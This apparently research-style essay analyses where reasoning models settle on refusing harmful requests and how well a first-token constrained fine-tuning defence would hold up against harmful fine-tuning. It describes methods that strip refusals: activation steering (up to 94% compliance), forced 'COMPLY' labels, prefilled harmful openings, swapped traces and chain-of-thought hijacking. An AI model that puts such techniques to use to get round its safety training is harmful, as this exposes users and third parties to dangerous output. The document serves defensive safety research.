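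The researchers combined this steering with different treatments of the trace. They tried steering at each layer in turn, and the steering figures are the highest rates they reached.

| Trace | Steering | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the prompt | 39% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the trace | 43% |
| Removed | Direction from the end of the prompt | 70% |
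| Regenerated under steering | Direction from the end of the prompt | 94% |
| Replaced with one written under steering | None | 48% |

With the original trace kept, steering failed to reverse most refusals. Steering was much more effective with the trace removed, which suggests that the text of the trace had helped preserve the refusals. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, nearly all of its refusals disappeared.

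The last row best isolates the trace's effect, because the researchers changed only the trace and left the activations alone. The model complied with 48 requests that it had previously refused, but it still refused 52 despite having a trace that leaned towards compliance in its context. The trace therefore strongly influenced the answer but did not fully determine it. By contrast, a model trained with RECAP, described above, almost always answered safely after a fully flawed trace, so training can change how closely the answer follows the trace.

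Yang, Meier and colleagues don't report how often R1-8B complied with these requests when they removed the trace without steering. Removing the trace could by itself account for some of the increase from 39% to 70%. It seems unlikely to account for much, since Chen and colleagues found the same model safer with the trace switched off, and Yin and colleagues found that shortening the trace increased refusals.

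The direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so steering along it may make the model misclassify a request as harmless instead of weakening refusal directly. The researchers classified answers with a safety model that agreed with human labels in 86% of 50 test cases. Classification errors probably don't explain differences as large as those between 39%, 70% and 94%, but the researchers studied only one reasoning model, and others may behave differently.

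Some evidence from other models suggests that refusal is harder to remove through a single direction when the model produces a reasoning trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the activations of their four models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% relative to the original models.

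Even text with no bearing on safety can matter, as *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that long unrelated reasoning weakens refusal.

### A decision placed after an assessment

The researchers had to infer where the models above made their decision. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues instead trained models to write the decision as a label, such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", between the assessment and the reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded either a correct decision or a safe reply, depending on the version.

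The KL divergence between the trained version and an untrained one with the same instructions peaked near the decision, not at the first tokens. This measurement is indirect. To score both versions on identical text, the researchers used an answer from a base model that had received no such instructions, so the text contains neither an assessment nor a decision. They marked the decision's location using the positions where the trained model normally writes it. The curve therefore shows how far apart the two versions' predictions are at each position in an ordinary answer, which may differ from how they diverge when writing in their own format. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning trace, so the curve doesn't show where in that trace the model settles whether to refuse.

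Changing the decision is a more direct test. On 104 harmful final turns from multi-turn attacks, the researchers replaced the assessment and decision with a standard text ending in a label they chose. The untrained version was safe in every case when the label was "REFUSE" and became far less safe when it was "COMPLY". With "COMPLY" forced, the trained models remained much safer than their untrained counterparts, and one trained Llama model was almost unaffected. Training had evidently changed the reply as well as the decision.

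The start of the reply could also override the decision to refuse. When the researchers forced a refusal and then prefilled the beginning of a harmful reply, a handful of tokens removed most of the untrained versions' safety. The trained Llama model's safety fell more gradually as the prefix grew, but training helped Qwen3-8B only slightly.

The written decision also mattered during training. Of the changes Ma and colleagues tested on Llama, removing the decision line reduced safety the most, even though the model still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. In this format, the words that influence safety most come after some reasoning and before the reply. Ordinary reasoning models don't have to write an explicit decision and may not have a single token that has the same effect.

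### How long traces on harmful requests are

"Later reasoning" could mean the second sentence of a trace or the thousandth. Concerns about first-token defences are often about traces thousands of tokens long, but the available examples of refusals are much shorter.

Yang, Meier and colleagues print a trace in which R1-8B refuses to write a defamatory article about a US president. The trace is roughly 300 words long, or about 400 tokens at four tokens for every three words. The model starts by discussing the ethics of the request and why the user might want it, and first proposes to refuse after nearly 200 words. In another of their examples, about breaking into an official's email account, the model notes at the outset that the request is illegal, then considers possible methods at length before returning to refusal. A reader could not tell from the middle of that trace that the model was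 going to refuse.

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning can be much shorter. Yamaguchi and colleagues quote a refusal trace of about 70 words, or roughly 90 tokens, in which the model identifies the request as disallowed, cites a policy and concludes that it must refuse. That request was plainly harmful, so the model may reason for longer about borderline ones.

These are individual examples, not averages, and printed examples may be shorter than typical traces. Still, they don't support the premise that a model typically refuses a direct harmful request only after thousands of tokens. A few hundred tokens seems a better guess for models like R1-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B may often refuse a clearly harmful request after fewer than a hundred. Both lengths are still much longer than the five tokens that Qi and colleagues constrain most tightly.

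### Why the early and late findings can both hold

Ri and colleagues found that a probe could predict refusal at the first token of the trace and that answers varied little after the first 20% of it. This seems to conflict with the gradual change during the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, which both groups tested, but the choice of prompts explains much of the difference. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set of prompts, while the sentence-by-sentence experiment used only those on which different traces led to different outcomes.

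Such prompts can't be common for GPT-OSS-20B. Its average standard deviation given the prompt was 0.045. If a share $s$ of prompts reached the selection threshold of 0.43, they would contribute at least $0.43s$ to that average, so

$$0.43\,s \le 0.045, \qquad s \le 0.105.$$

At most about a tenth of the prompts could have had outcomes that varied this much. By the same calculation, the limit is about half for R1-8B and about a quarter for Qwen3-8B. The true shares may be much lower. These limits are still consistent with a model responding predictably to most prompts while the trace determines the outcome on the rest.

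Another difference is that Ri and colleagues seem to have made the model answer immediately after cutting off the trace, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let it finish reasoning. Immediate answers can agree even if further reasoning would have changed them, so low variation in the first test is compatible with high variation in the second.

Probes described as detecting refusal may measure different things. For R1-8B, *First Token Matters* reports that the refusal signal collapses at the first generated token. Yin and colleagues report that the signal stays high in poorly aligned models until the closing tokens. The first study's directions reflect how a chat model opens its reply, while the second's probe may detect harmful content. The two findings would conflict if they described the same signal, but they could both be right if the studies measured different ones.

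The resampling results for R1-8B suggest that the plateau in the refusal score reflects recognition of harm. On the selected prompts, an opening sentence was often enough to make compliance almost certain. If the refusal score stayed high through traces like these, it could not be tracking the eventual answer. Nobody has checked this on the same traces, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The explanation would also fit Ri and colleagues' finding that traces leading to refusal and compliance were hard to tell apart in the middle and easier to separate at the end.

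Most of these studies report positions as a percentage of the trace, which hides large differences in length. A 20-token opening sentence is 5% of a 400-token trace, while the halfway point of GPT-OSS-20B's 90-token example is token 45. "Early" in R1-8B and "halfway" in GPT-OSS-20B could therefore be only about 25 tokens apart.

A more direct experiment would use prompts not selected for their variability, cut each trace after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1, 5, 20 or 100, and let the model finish it each time. This would show how often the outcome can still change after the model has written the few tokens that a first-token defence protects.

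## What a first-token constraint protects in a reasoning model

Qi and colleagues tested constrained fine-tuning on chat models, so what it would preserve in a reasoning model has to be inferred from how the model's probabilities combine and from measurements of where refusal is determined. The calculations and predictions below are such inferences, not experimental results.

### Refusal as a sum over traces

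A reasoning model writes a trace $z$ and then a final answer $y$. As Yang and colleagues write it, the probability of the whole output is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace. Summing over every trace and every answer that refuses gives

$$P_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_z P_\theta(z \mid x)\,\rho_\theta(x, z),$$

where $\rho_\theta(x,z)$ is the probability that the final answer refuses once the model has written trace $z$. The overall refusal rate is an average of $\rho$, weighted by how often the model writes each trace.

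In one example, Yamaguchi and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. They took five of its traces and sampled ten answers after each. The model complied fully in all ten answers for two of the traces and refused in all ten for the other three. So $\rho$ was close to 0 or 1 for each trace, and the overall refusal rate of 60% came entirely from differences between traces.

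Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The resulting change in the refusal rate splits exactly into two sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_z \big[P_{\theta'}(z \mid x) - P_\theta(z \mid x)\big]\,\rho_\theta(x,z)}_{\text{different traces}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z P_{\theta'}(z \mid x)\,\big[\rho_{\theta'}(x,z) - \rho_\theta(x,z)\big]}_{\text{different answers to the same trace}}.$$

Which of these a constraint limits depends on where in the output the developer puts it.

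### Constraining the start of the final answer

A developer could apply the tight constraint to the first five tokens after the end-of-thinking marker. This is easy in training because the end of the trace is marked in every example. If the constraint works perfectly, $\rho$ stays the same for every trace and the "different answers" sum is zero, but nothing limits the "different traces" sum.

Take a model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time after a safe trace and 2% of the time after an unsafe one. Before fine-tuning, 95% of its traces are safe. Fine-tuning cuts that share to 10%. The refusal rate goes from

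$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.02 \approx 0.12.$$

The model now complies with most harmful requests even though it responds to any given trace exactly as it did before.

These figures are made up, and the 2% matters most. The table repeats the calculation with two published values in place of the 2%. R1-8B still refused 52 of 100 harmful requests after the researchers replaced its trace with one written under steering. A model trained with RECAP answered safely 98% of the time after a fully flawed trace.

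| Refusal rate after an unsafe trace | Overall, 95% safe traces | Overall, 10% safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (made up) | 94% | 12% |
| 52% (R1-8B) | 97% | 57% |
| 98% (RECAP) | 99% | 98% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different requests and different kinds of flawed trace, and RECAP's figure counts safe answers rather than refusals. They suggest that an answer constraint is far more useful in a model that already recovers from bad reasoning. The constraint preserves the original model's usual response to an unsafe trace, even if that response is to comply.

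This gap is likely to matter in practice because of how the loss works. In a harmful training example that includes a trace, the trace normally leads up to the harmful answer. The original model already gives a compliant opening a high probability after such a trace, so the constraint has little to resist. The larger errors, and so the larger gradients, are in the trace. If an example instead paired a refusing trace with a harmful answer, the original model would give the harmful opening a very low probability, and the constraint would resist it strongly. Fine-tuning under an answer constraint is therefore likely to remove refusals mainly by changing the traces.

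### Constraining the start of the trace

If the developer counts from the beginning of the output, as Qi and colleagues did, the five protected tokens belong to the trace. Let $a$ stand for those opening tokens. The refusal rate is also

$$P_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_a P_\theta(a \mid x)\,P_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x, a).$$

A perfect constraint keeps $P_\theta(a \mid x)$ unchanged, but it does not directly preserve $P_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x, a)$, which depends on everything the model generates from the sixth token onwards.

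The same was true in chat models, and the constraint still worked. This is probably because an opening such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" makes a refusal much more likely, and because that link comes from ordinary language as much as from safety training. Even the base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers after either phrase. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples seldom breaks a pattern this general. "Okay, so I" has no link to refusal, because people write it before all kinds of reasoning.

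The constraint may not even be active at the first token. In the final layer of one reasoning model, Yang and colleagues found a probability of 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright" as the opening word. A training trace that begins with "Okay" can raise that probability by a factor of 1.8 at most. With Qi and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.5$ for the first token, the gradient weight would never fall below 0.85. (Where the model itself writes the marker that opens the trace, the marker takes up part of the five-token window as well.)

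The protection from the other four tokens depends on where safe and unsafe openings diverge. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples from R1-8B, two opening sentences for a request to create a hoax website began "Okay, so the user", and the model always refused after them. Two others began "Okay, so I need" and had average compliance scores of 0.60 and 0.77. These openings differ within the first five tokens, counting the comma as one, so a constraint that kept the original share of each would preserve some refusals.

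For a request to write insulting comments about a classmate, it falls outside them:

| Part of the opening sentence, after "Okay, so" | R1-8B, average compliance score |
|---|---|
| "I need to figure out how to respond" | 0.11 |
| "I need to come up with some comments to leave" | 0.99 |

If the model wrote these two sentences equally often, its average score would be 0.55. Fine-tuning could raise the average to 0.99 by making the model always write the sentence about leaving comments, without changing the first five tokens.

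The full set of 28 sentences gives a rough idea of how common this is. Among pairs of sentences for the same prompt, compliance scores differ by 0.38 on average when the first five tokens match and by 0.55 when they don't. (This assumes that the tokeniser splits "I'm" into two tokens, as is usual.) So the first five tokens carry some information about the outcome, but sentences that begin identically can still lead to very different results. Only 11 pairs match, all from prompts the researchers selected because different traces led to different outcomes.

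### Widening the window to the first sentence

A wider window would cover more of the points where openings diverge. The 28 opening sentences are 12 to 31 words long, or roughly 16 to 41 tokens, so a window of about 40 tokens would cover nearly all of them. After 16 of the sentences, R1-8B's average score was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. For those, preserving the opening sentence's probability would nearly preserve the outcome, as long as the model still responded to the sentence in the same way. After the other 12, the averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.87, so later reasoning or the final answer could still change the result.

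The condition that the model responds in the same way may not hold after fine-tuning. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured these scores in a model with fixed weights, whereas fine-tuning can change what follows a sentence as well as how often the model writes it. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-7B, which DeepSeek built on a different base model, so the link may be fairly robust. However, DeepSeek trained both models on outputs from the same teacher, and neither result involves harmful fine-tuning.

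A longer window also needs a tighter constraint at each token. Suppose fine-tuning makes each token of a 20-token unsafe sentence 10% more likely. The whole sentence becomes $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as likely. Yet with $\beta = 2$, the gradient weight at each token is still about 0.9, so the constraint has barely started to act. Tightening it would also slow the learning of new trace openings on harmless tasks. The slowdown might be small when the customer's training traces open much like the model's own.

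For GPT-OSS-20B, whose outcomes settled more gradually on the selected prompts, a window of one sentence should protect less.

### Token probabilities and hidden states

Constraining the first token of the trace might help a model little, even if its outcome is predictable at that token. The probe trained by Ri and colleagues predicts the outcome from the hidden state. Constrained fine-tuning instead acts on the probability of the word, which by itself predicts almost nothing.

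The two are linked, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state $h$:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W h),$$

where $W$ is a fixed-size table of weights with one row per vocabulary token. R1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. If a fine-tuned model kept the same $W$ and matched the original's probability for every token exactly, its final hidden state could hardly differ from the original's. In that sense, a strict enough constraint on the whole distribution would protect the hidden state too.

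An approximate match is a much weaker constraint than an exact one. Suppose the hidden state shifts so that the probability of opening the trace with "Sorry" falls from one in a million to one in a billion. This is a large shift, lowering the score for "Sorry" by about 7 relative to other tokens' scores. But the KL divergence it causes is less than 0.00001, because the word was already so unlikely. Qi and colleagues' loss would change even less, because it depends only on the probability of the training example's own token, which here is "Okay".

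Fine-tuning could also change the information that the rest of the trace draws on while leaving "Okay" just as likely. These models are all transformers, which use the final layer's state at each position only to predict the next token. When they process later tokens, their attention heads use that position's states from earlier layers. A signal that a probe finds in the final layer therefore isn't necessarily the one that steers the trace, although earlier layers may well carry a version of it.

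There is some evidence that fine-tuning can change the early signal. Ri and colleagues repeated their first-token measurement on models after additional safety training. Two methods that trained on traces from other sources lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, and one of them used only about 1,000 examples. Methods that trained on the model's own traces left it roughly unchanged. Ri and colleagues studied safety training, not attacks, and their results don't show whether the probability of the first word changed too.

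A developer who wanted to protect that signal could penalise changes in the hidden states themselves, in several layers, at the start of the trace. Whether this would preserve refusals depends on whether the protected part of the state causes them, which a probe alone can't establish. Steering provides better evidence, and steering with Yang and colleagues' refusal directions changed how often R1-7B and R1-8B complied. But the models' weights were fixed, so this is little evidence about whether holding the directions in place would preserve refusals under fine-tuning.

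### Training data without traces

Much fine-tuning data consists of prompts and answers with no reasoning in between. When a customer fine-tunes a reasoning model on such data, the first trained tokens are the start of the final answer. The effect of a first-token constraint then depends on how the training program formats each example.

One option is to put an empty trace before the answer. The constraint then helps preserve $\rho(x, \varnothing)$, the probability of refusing after an empty trace. But in ordinary use the model writes a trace, so its refusal rate depends on $P(z \mid x)$ and on $\rho(x,z)$ for nonempty traces. Neither term appears in the loss. Fine-tuning can still change both, though only indirectly, because the same weights produce every part of the output.

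Ri and colleagues found that, for most prompts, the usual outcome was the same with and without a trace. So in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, $\rho(x,\varnothing)$ predicts fairly well what the model will do when it reasons. If that link survived fine-tuning, protecting the answer after an empty trace would also protect most refusals after a real one. But nothing in the training enforces the link, so it might not survive.

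After fine-tuning on harmful data without traces, the model may go on writing safe traces much as before, because no example trains it to write different ones. These traces would support refusal even if the answers had become less safe. The steering experiment on R1-8B also suggests that traces support refusal, since steering reversed far fewer refusals when the original trace was in place. If so, harmful data without traces should do less damage than harmful data with them, at least while the model continues to reason before it answers.

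The other option is to put the answer where the trace would normally start. Training then teaches the model to skip its trace, and the constraint would strongly resist this. If the original model gives an answer's first word a probability of one in a million at that position, the gradient weight falls to 0.02 by the time the probability reaches 1%, even with $\beta = 0.5$. This would help preserve the habit of reasoning first, but it would also hinder a harmless customer who wants direct answers. If the model did learn to skip the trace, it would behave like a chat model, and the results on chat models would apply to it more directly.

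### Four placements and three settling points

How much each placement of the constraint would protect depends on when the outcome is settled. The table shows predictions, based on the arguments above, for harmful fine-tuning on data that includes traces. The trace opening and the answer opening are the first five tokens of each.

| Constrained tokens | Settled at the first trace token | Settled by the opening sentence | Settled at the end of the trace |
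|---|---|---|---|
| Trace opening | Uncertain: preserves the word, but perhaps not the hidden state | Partial: helps where safe and unsafe sentences diverge within five tokens | Little |
| Answer opening | Little, unless the answer ignores the trace | Little: the sentence shapes the trace, and the answer follows it | A lot if the closing marker is decisive, little if the preceding text is |
| Both | Uncertain, for the same reason as the trace opening alone | Partial | The same as the answer opening alone |
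| Every position | A lot, at a high cost to learning | A lot, at a high cost to learning | A lot, at a high cost to learning |

Two of the predictions for the answer opening depend on what "settled" means. An outcome might be predictable at the first token because the answer depends only on the prompt, not on the trace. In that case $\rho$ is the same for every trace, and holding it fixed would preserve refusals however much the traces changed. Alternatively, the early hidden state might affect the outcome by leading the model to write a certain kind of trace. The experiments that swapped traces support the second reading for at least some requests, since the answer often changed with the trace.

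The end of the trace is similarly ambiguous. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score in some models dropped at the closing marker. If fine-tuning removed refusals by deepening that drop, a constraint on the tokens just after the marker would be in the right place. But an outcome can also settle late because each sentence of the trace adds to the case for complying. The constraint would then preserve the model's normal response to a trace that already contained the case for complying.

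Constraining every position removes the need to know where the outcome is settled. However, a strong constraint at every position left Llama-2-7B-Chat with almost no accuracy on GSM8k. The loss in accuracy might be smaller for a reasoning model fine-tuned on traces that resemble its own, because the constraint mostly resists tokens that were unlikely under the original model. The loss would probably be large for a customer who wants the model to reason in a new way.

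In R1-8B, widening the window at the start of the trace should help more than adding a constraint on the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, neither change should help much on requests where the outcome depends on the trace, because the model's answers almost always follow from its traces, and its traces settle on an outcome gradually.

Researchers could test this reasoning by having the fine-tuned model write the trace for a harmful request and the original model write the final answer. If the original complies far more often than it does after its own traces, fine-tuning has damaged the traces, and no constraint on the answer's opening could have prevented that. If the original mostly refuses while the fine-tuned model complies after the same traces, the damage is in the answers. These two differences in compliance correspond exactly to the two sums in the formula for the change in refusal, so researchers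 could measure how much each contributes without knowing where in the trace the outcome is decided.

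## Why a long trace gives fine-tuning more positions to shift

A five-token constraint leaves most of a reasoning model's output free to change, wherever the developer puts it, because the trace can run to thousands of tokens. Fine-tuning therefore has more positions to shift than in a chat model, which allows a larger total change. Whether this makes refusals easier to undo depends on how much each position influences refusal. The calculations below use assumed rates, except for the measurements credited to particular researchers.

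### Adding up divergence over an output

Let $\pi$ be the safe original and $\pi'$ the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence between them over whole outputs is a sum with one term per position:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

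This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves for language models. The log probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is also a sum over tokens. Averaging this sum over the fine-tuned model's outputs gives the formula. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes that the formula also holds when outputs vary in length.

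A perfect five-token constraint limits only the first five terms. No term can be negative, so later positions can only add to the total.

Five tokens cover a smaller share of a longer output. Qi and colleagues give an example of a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For reasoning outputs, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the lengths of 10,000 training examples, counting both the trace and the final answer. The examples come from AM-DeepSeek, a public collection of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The table also includes estimated lengths for the two refusal traces described earlier. The last column is for the greatest depth at which Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover.

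| Output | Tokens | First 5 tokens | First 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B refusal trace | about 90 | 5.6% | all |
| Llama-2 chat refusal | 325 | 1.5% | 31% |
| R1-8B refusal trace | about 400 | 1.3% | 25% |
| AM-DeepSeek, median | 1,572 | 0.3% | 6% |
| AM-DeepSeek, mean | 2,408 | 0.2% | 4% |
| AM-DeepSeek, longest | 25,127 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

AM-DeepSeek contains no harmful requests, and the two refusal traces are much shorter than its typical example. So a trace that refuses a direct harmful request may have no more free positions than a chat refusal. The long outputs matter more as training data, because fine-tuning adjusts the model's predictions at every position in them.

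### How much change it takes to lose refusals

Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every unprotected position by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), enough to move a choice between two tokens from 55/45 to 62/38. The total would be 3.2 nats over the 320 unprotected positions in the chat refusal and 24 nats over the 2,403 in the average AM-DeepSeek output. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory that models use while generating text, states the general rule that if the average divergence per position stays above some $\varepsilon$, the total over $T$ tokens is at least $\varepsilon T$.

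The total divergence $D$ limits how far the attack success rate can rise. Sorting outputs into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence between two models, by the data-processing inequality, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes among its background results. If the ASR goes from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$a' \log\frac{a'}{a} + (1-a')\log\frac{1-a'}{1-a} \le D.$$

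Llama-2-7B-Chat started with an ASR of 1.5%. From there, 3.2 nats would allow an ASR of up to about 86%, and anything above 4.2 nats would allow 100%. On these assumptions, an ordinary chat reply already has enough unprotected positions for fine-tuning to remove nearly all refusals. Yet constrained fine-tuning preserved most of Llama-2's refusals, probably because they depended mostly on the protected positions. A long trace weakens the defence only if it makes refusals depend more on unprotected positions.

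Length would matter more to a provider who wanted a guarantee. To keep the ASR at or below 10% by this inequality, the provider would have to hold the total divergence under about 0.11 nats. That allows an average of 0.00034 nats per position over 320 positions, or 0.000045 over 2,403, so the limit per position would be seven and a half times stricter for the longer output.

### Risk that builds up with each step

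The other half of the argument concerns the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a trace has $n$ reasoning steps, roughly one per sentence, and that step $i$ has probability $p_i$ of turning an output that was heading for refusal into one that complies. If compliance is permanent, the chance that the output ends in compliance is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If each step independently has a 0.001 probability of shifting, the chance that at least one step shifts in a 100-step trace is 9.5%. At 0.01 per step, the chance is 63% for 100 steps and 9.6% for ten.

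These figures assume that each step has the same, independent risk, whatever the prompt and the preceding text. Real risk is probably concentrated in certain prompts. If a tenth of prompts had a risk of 0.1 at every step and the rest had none, the average risk per step would still be 0.01, but only about 10% of outputs would end in compliance.

The assumption that compliance is permanent is also doubtful, since models trained with RECAP recover throughout the trace. Let $a$ now be the chance per step of turning to compliance and $b$ the chance of turning back. Then

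$$P = \frac{a}{a+b}\big[1 - (1-a-b)^n\big].$$

| Chance of turning to compliance, per step | Chance of turning back, per step | Compliance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |

In the last row, compliance is 16% after 50 steps and never exceeds 17%, so extra length adds almost no compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal signal of harm grew stronger as harmful text went on, so a longer output may even help a model notice a problem. Fine-tuning could also do damage without creating new turning points. In the table, lowering the chance of turning back from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise compliance from 17% to 52%.

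The rate has been measured only in models that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. Ri and colleagues measured 0.10 influential changes of stance per trace in Qwen3-8B, which would be 0.001 per sentence over a 100-sentence trace. The rate of turning to compliance could be lower, because some of those changes moved the model towards refusal and many may have shifted the odds without reversing the outcome. But the count leaves out sentences that affect the answer without a visible change of stance.

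### How influence divides among positions

A longer trace doesn't create more influence over the outcome. For a given prompt, let $r_k$ be the probability that the model will refuse, given the first $k$ tokens it has written. This starts at the overall refusal rate $r_0$ and ends at 0 or 1. Each new token can raise or lower it, but the average change is zero. It follows that

$$r_0(1-r_0) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \mathbb{E}\big[(r_k - r_{k-1})^2\big].$$

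The left side is at most 0.25, however long the output. For a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time, it is 0.09. If that were spread evenly over 400 tokens, the typical change per token would be 1.5 percentage points, and over 2,408 tokens it would be 0.6 points. If a few tokens have large effects, the others must have even smaller ones. However, the identity applies to a model with fixed weights, and fine-tuning can change both $r_0$ and the positions that matter.

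Measurements on other tasks also show that training changes some positions much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in another. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in harmful fine-tuning, changed many more positions, raising divergence across the whole response and especially near the start. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found larger shifts after supervised training than after reinforcement learning.

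In *The Imitation Game* (2026), 5.5% of the tokens a fine-tuned model chose ranked below third in the original model's predictions. At that rate, a 325-token output would contain about 18 such tokens, and a 2,408-token output about 132. Many of the shifts after supervised training involved formatting and descriptive words, which may not affect refusal.

Changing a few tokens can still alter the result. The Qwen Pilot Team had the original model write solutions to competition problems but replaced an average of 38 tokens per response, about 4%, with a trained version's choices. Accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, about the trained version's level. The rise was gradual as the team allowed more replacements, which shows that important tokens can lie deep in a reasoning output. Refusal may depend on fewer decisions than a mathematical solution does.

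As described earlier, confident predictions have small gradients, which should limit change at late positions where the model is confident. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that if a model gives the next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its next-token distribution is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a limit on the gradient of the vocabulary scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.14C$. But in tests on two Llama base models, later tokens in refusals and harmful answers had average probabilities closer to 0.5, where the bound is $C$ and therefore guarantees no reduction.

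Late positions in a trace may be even less predictable, since a model can often continue its reasoning in several ways. The Qwen Pilot Team found that the largest changes from supervised training tended to occur where the original model was uncertain. This somewhat supports the idea that a long trace gives fine-tuning more positions to shift.

### How training code averages the loss

Longer training examples don't necessarily change the model more. The fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens, but training code usually divides it by a count. Many developers fine-tune public models with Hugging Face's software, and its Trainer program can divide by the number of predicted tokens in the whole batch, according to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*. Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning as a service, also divides by the total number of tokens by default. Trainer could give tokens unequal weights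 when it split a batch into parts, until a correction described in Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024).

Under token averaging, each token in a batch of 64 examples has a weight of 1/20,800 if the examples are 325 tokens long and 1/154,112 if they are 2,408 tokens long. The weights add up to one in both cases, so the longer examples spread the same total weight across about seven times as many positions. Training therefore pushes less strongly for a change that depends on one late token, but it may push just as strongly for a change that many tokens reinforce.

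Ignoring any difference in gradient size, the first five tokens also account for less of the loss in the longer examples (0.2%) than in the shorter ones (1.5%). Long examples therefore put relatively more of the training pressure on later tokens, which a first-token constraint leaves almost free to change.

Other averaging rules give long traces different weights. In a batch with 63 examples of 325 tokens, one 2,408-token example has 10.5% of the weight under token averaging but 1.6% if every example counts equally. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF* gives the formula for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that averages within each response first. Constrained fine-tuning needs a custom loss function, and Trainer averages such a loss over tokens only if the developer's code includes the token count. Two implementations of the same defence could therefore weight long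 traces differently.

### One set of weights for every position

A model uses the same weights at every position, so training on one token can change its predictions at others. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, one update on a single example changes the log probability of the token at position $s$ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}) \approx \eta \sum_t w_t \, (g_s \cdot g_t),$$

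where $g_t$ is the gradient of the log probability of the token at position $t$, and $w_t$ is the constraint's gradient weight. The constraint shrinks $w_t$ at early positions. If early and late gradients point in similar directions, this also slows change later in the output. But the late tokens still contribute to the sum, so they can continue to move both their own predictions and the protected ones.

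Qi and colleagues preserved most refusals by tightening a weak constraint at only the first five positions. Later predictions may have changed little once the early tokens stopped contributing to training, or they may have changed a great deal without affecting the attack success rate, because the model still opened with a refusal. Prefilling the constrained model with a harmful start would help distinguish these cases. The difference is crucial for a reasoning model because an opening such as "Okay" does not prevent later positions from affecting whether the model complies.

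Partial constraints had mixed results in a related experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who constrained layers of the network instead of token positions. After fine-tuning on AM-DeepSeek made two Qwen2.5 models less safe, they retrained each with a penalty on movement along a safety direction in selected layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising five layers was enough to restore safety. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising seven layers nearly eliminated the average movement there, but movement persisted in later layers and safety did not recover. Extending the penalty to 14 layers brought the rate of harmful answers back to its original 10%.

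### New turning points or an earlier one moved

The main uncertainty is whether harmful fine-tuning creates new turning points late in the trace or mainly changes an early one. To measure this, researchers could have the original safe model write the first $k$ tokens of the trace and the fine-tuned model write the rest, then record the refusal rate, $F(k)$. $F(0)$ is the fine-tuned model's own refusal rate, and $F(5)$ is the rate that a perfect constraint on the first five tokens would preserve, ignoring the constraint's effects on later tokens through shared weights.

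If $F(5)$ were close to the original model's refusal rate, fine-tuning would mainly have changed how traces open, and their length would matter little. If $F(k)$ instead stayed low until the original model had written hundreds of tokens, the fine-tuned model would still be switching to compliance late in the trace. Repeating the test with refusal traces of different lengths would show whether longer ones fail more often.

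The closest existing evidence comes from Ri and colleagues' tests of further safety training. Training on the model's own traces reduced the number of stance changes that affected the answer, while training on traces from other sources left it roughly the same. One method that used the model's own traces still cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9%, so a large shift in refusal doesn't seem to require more of these stance changes.

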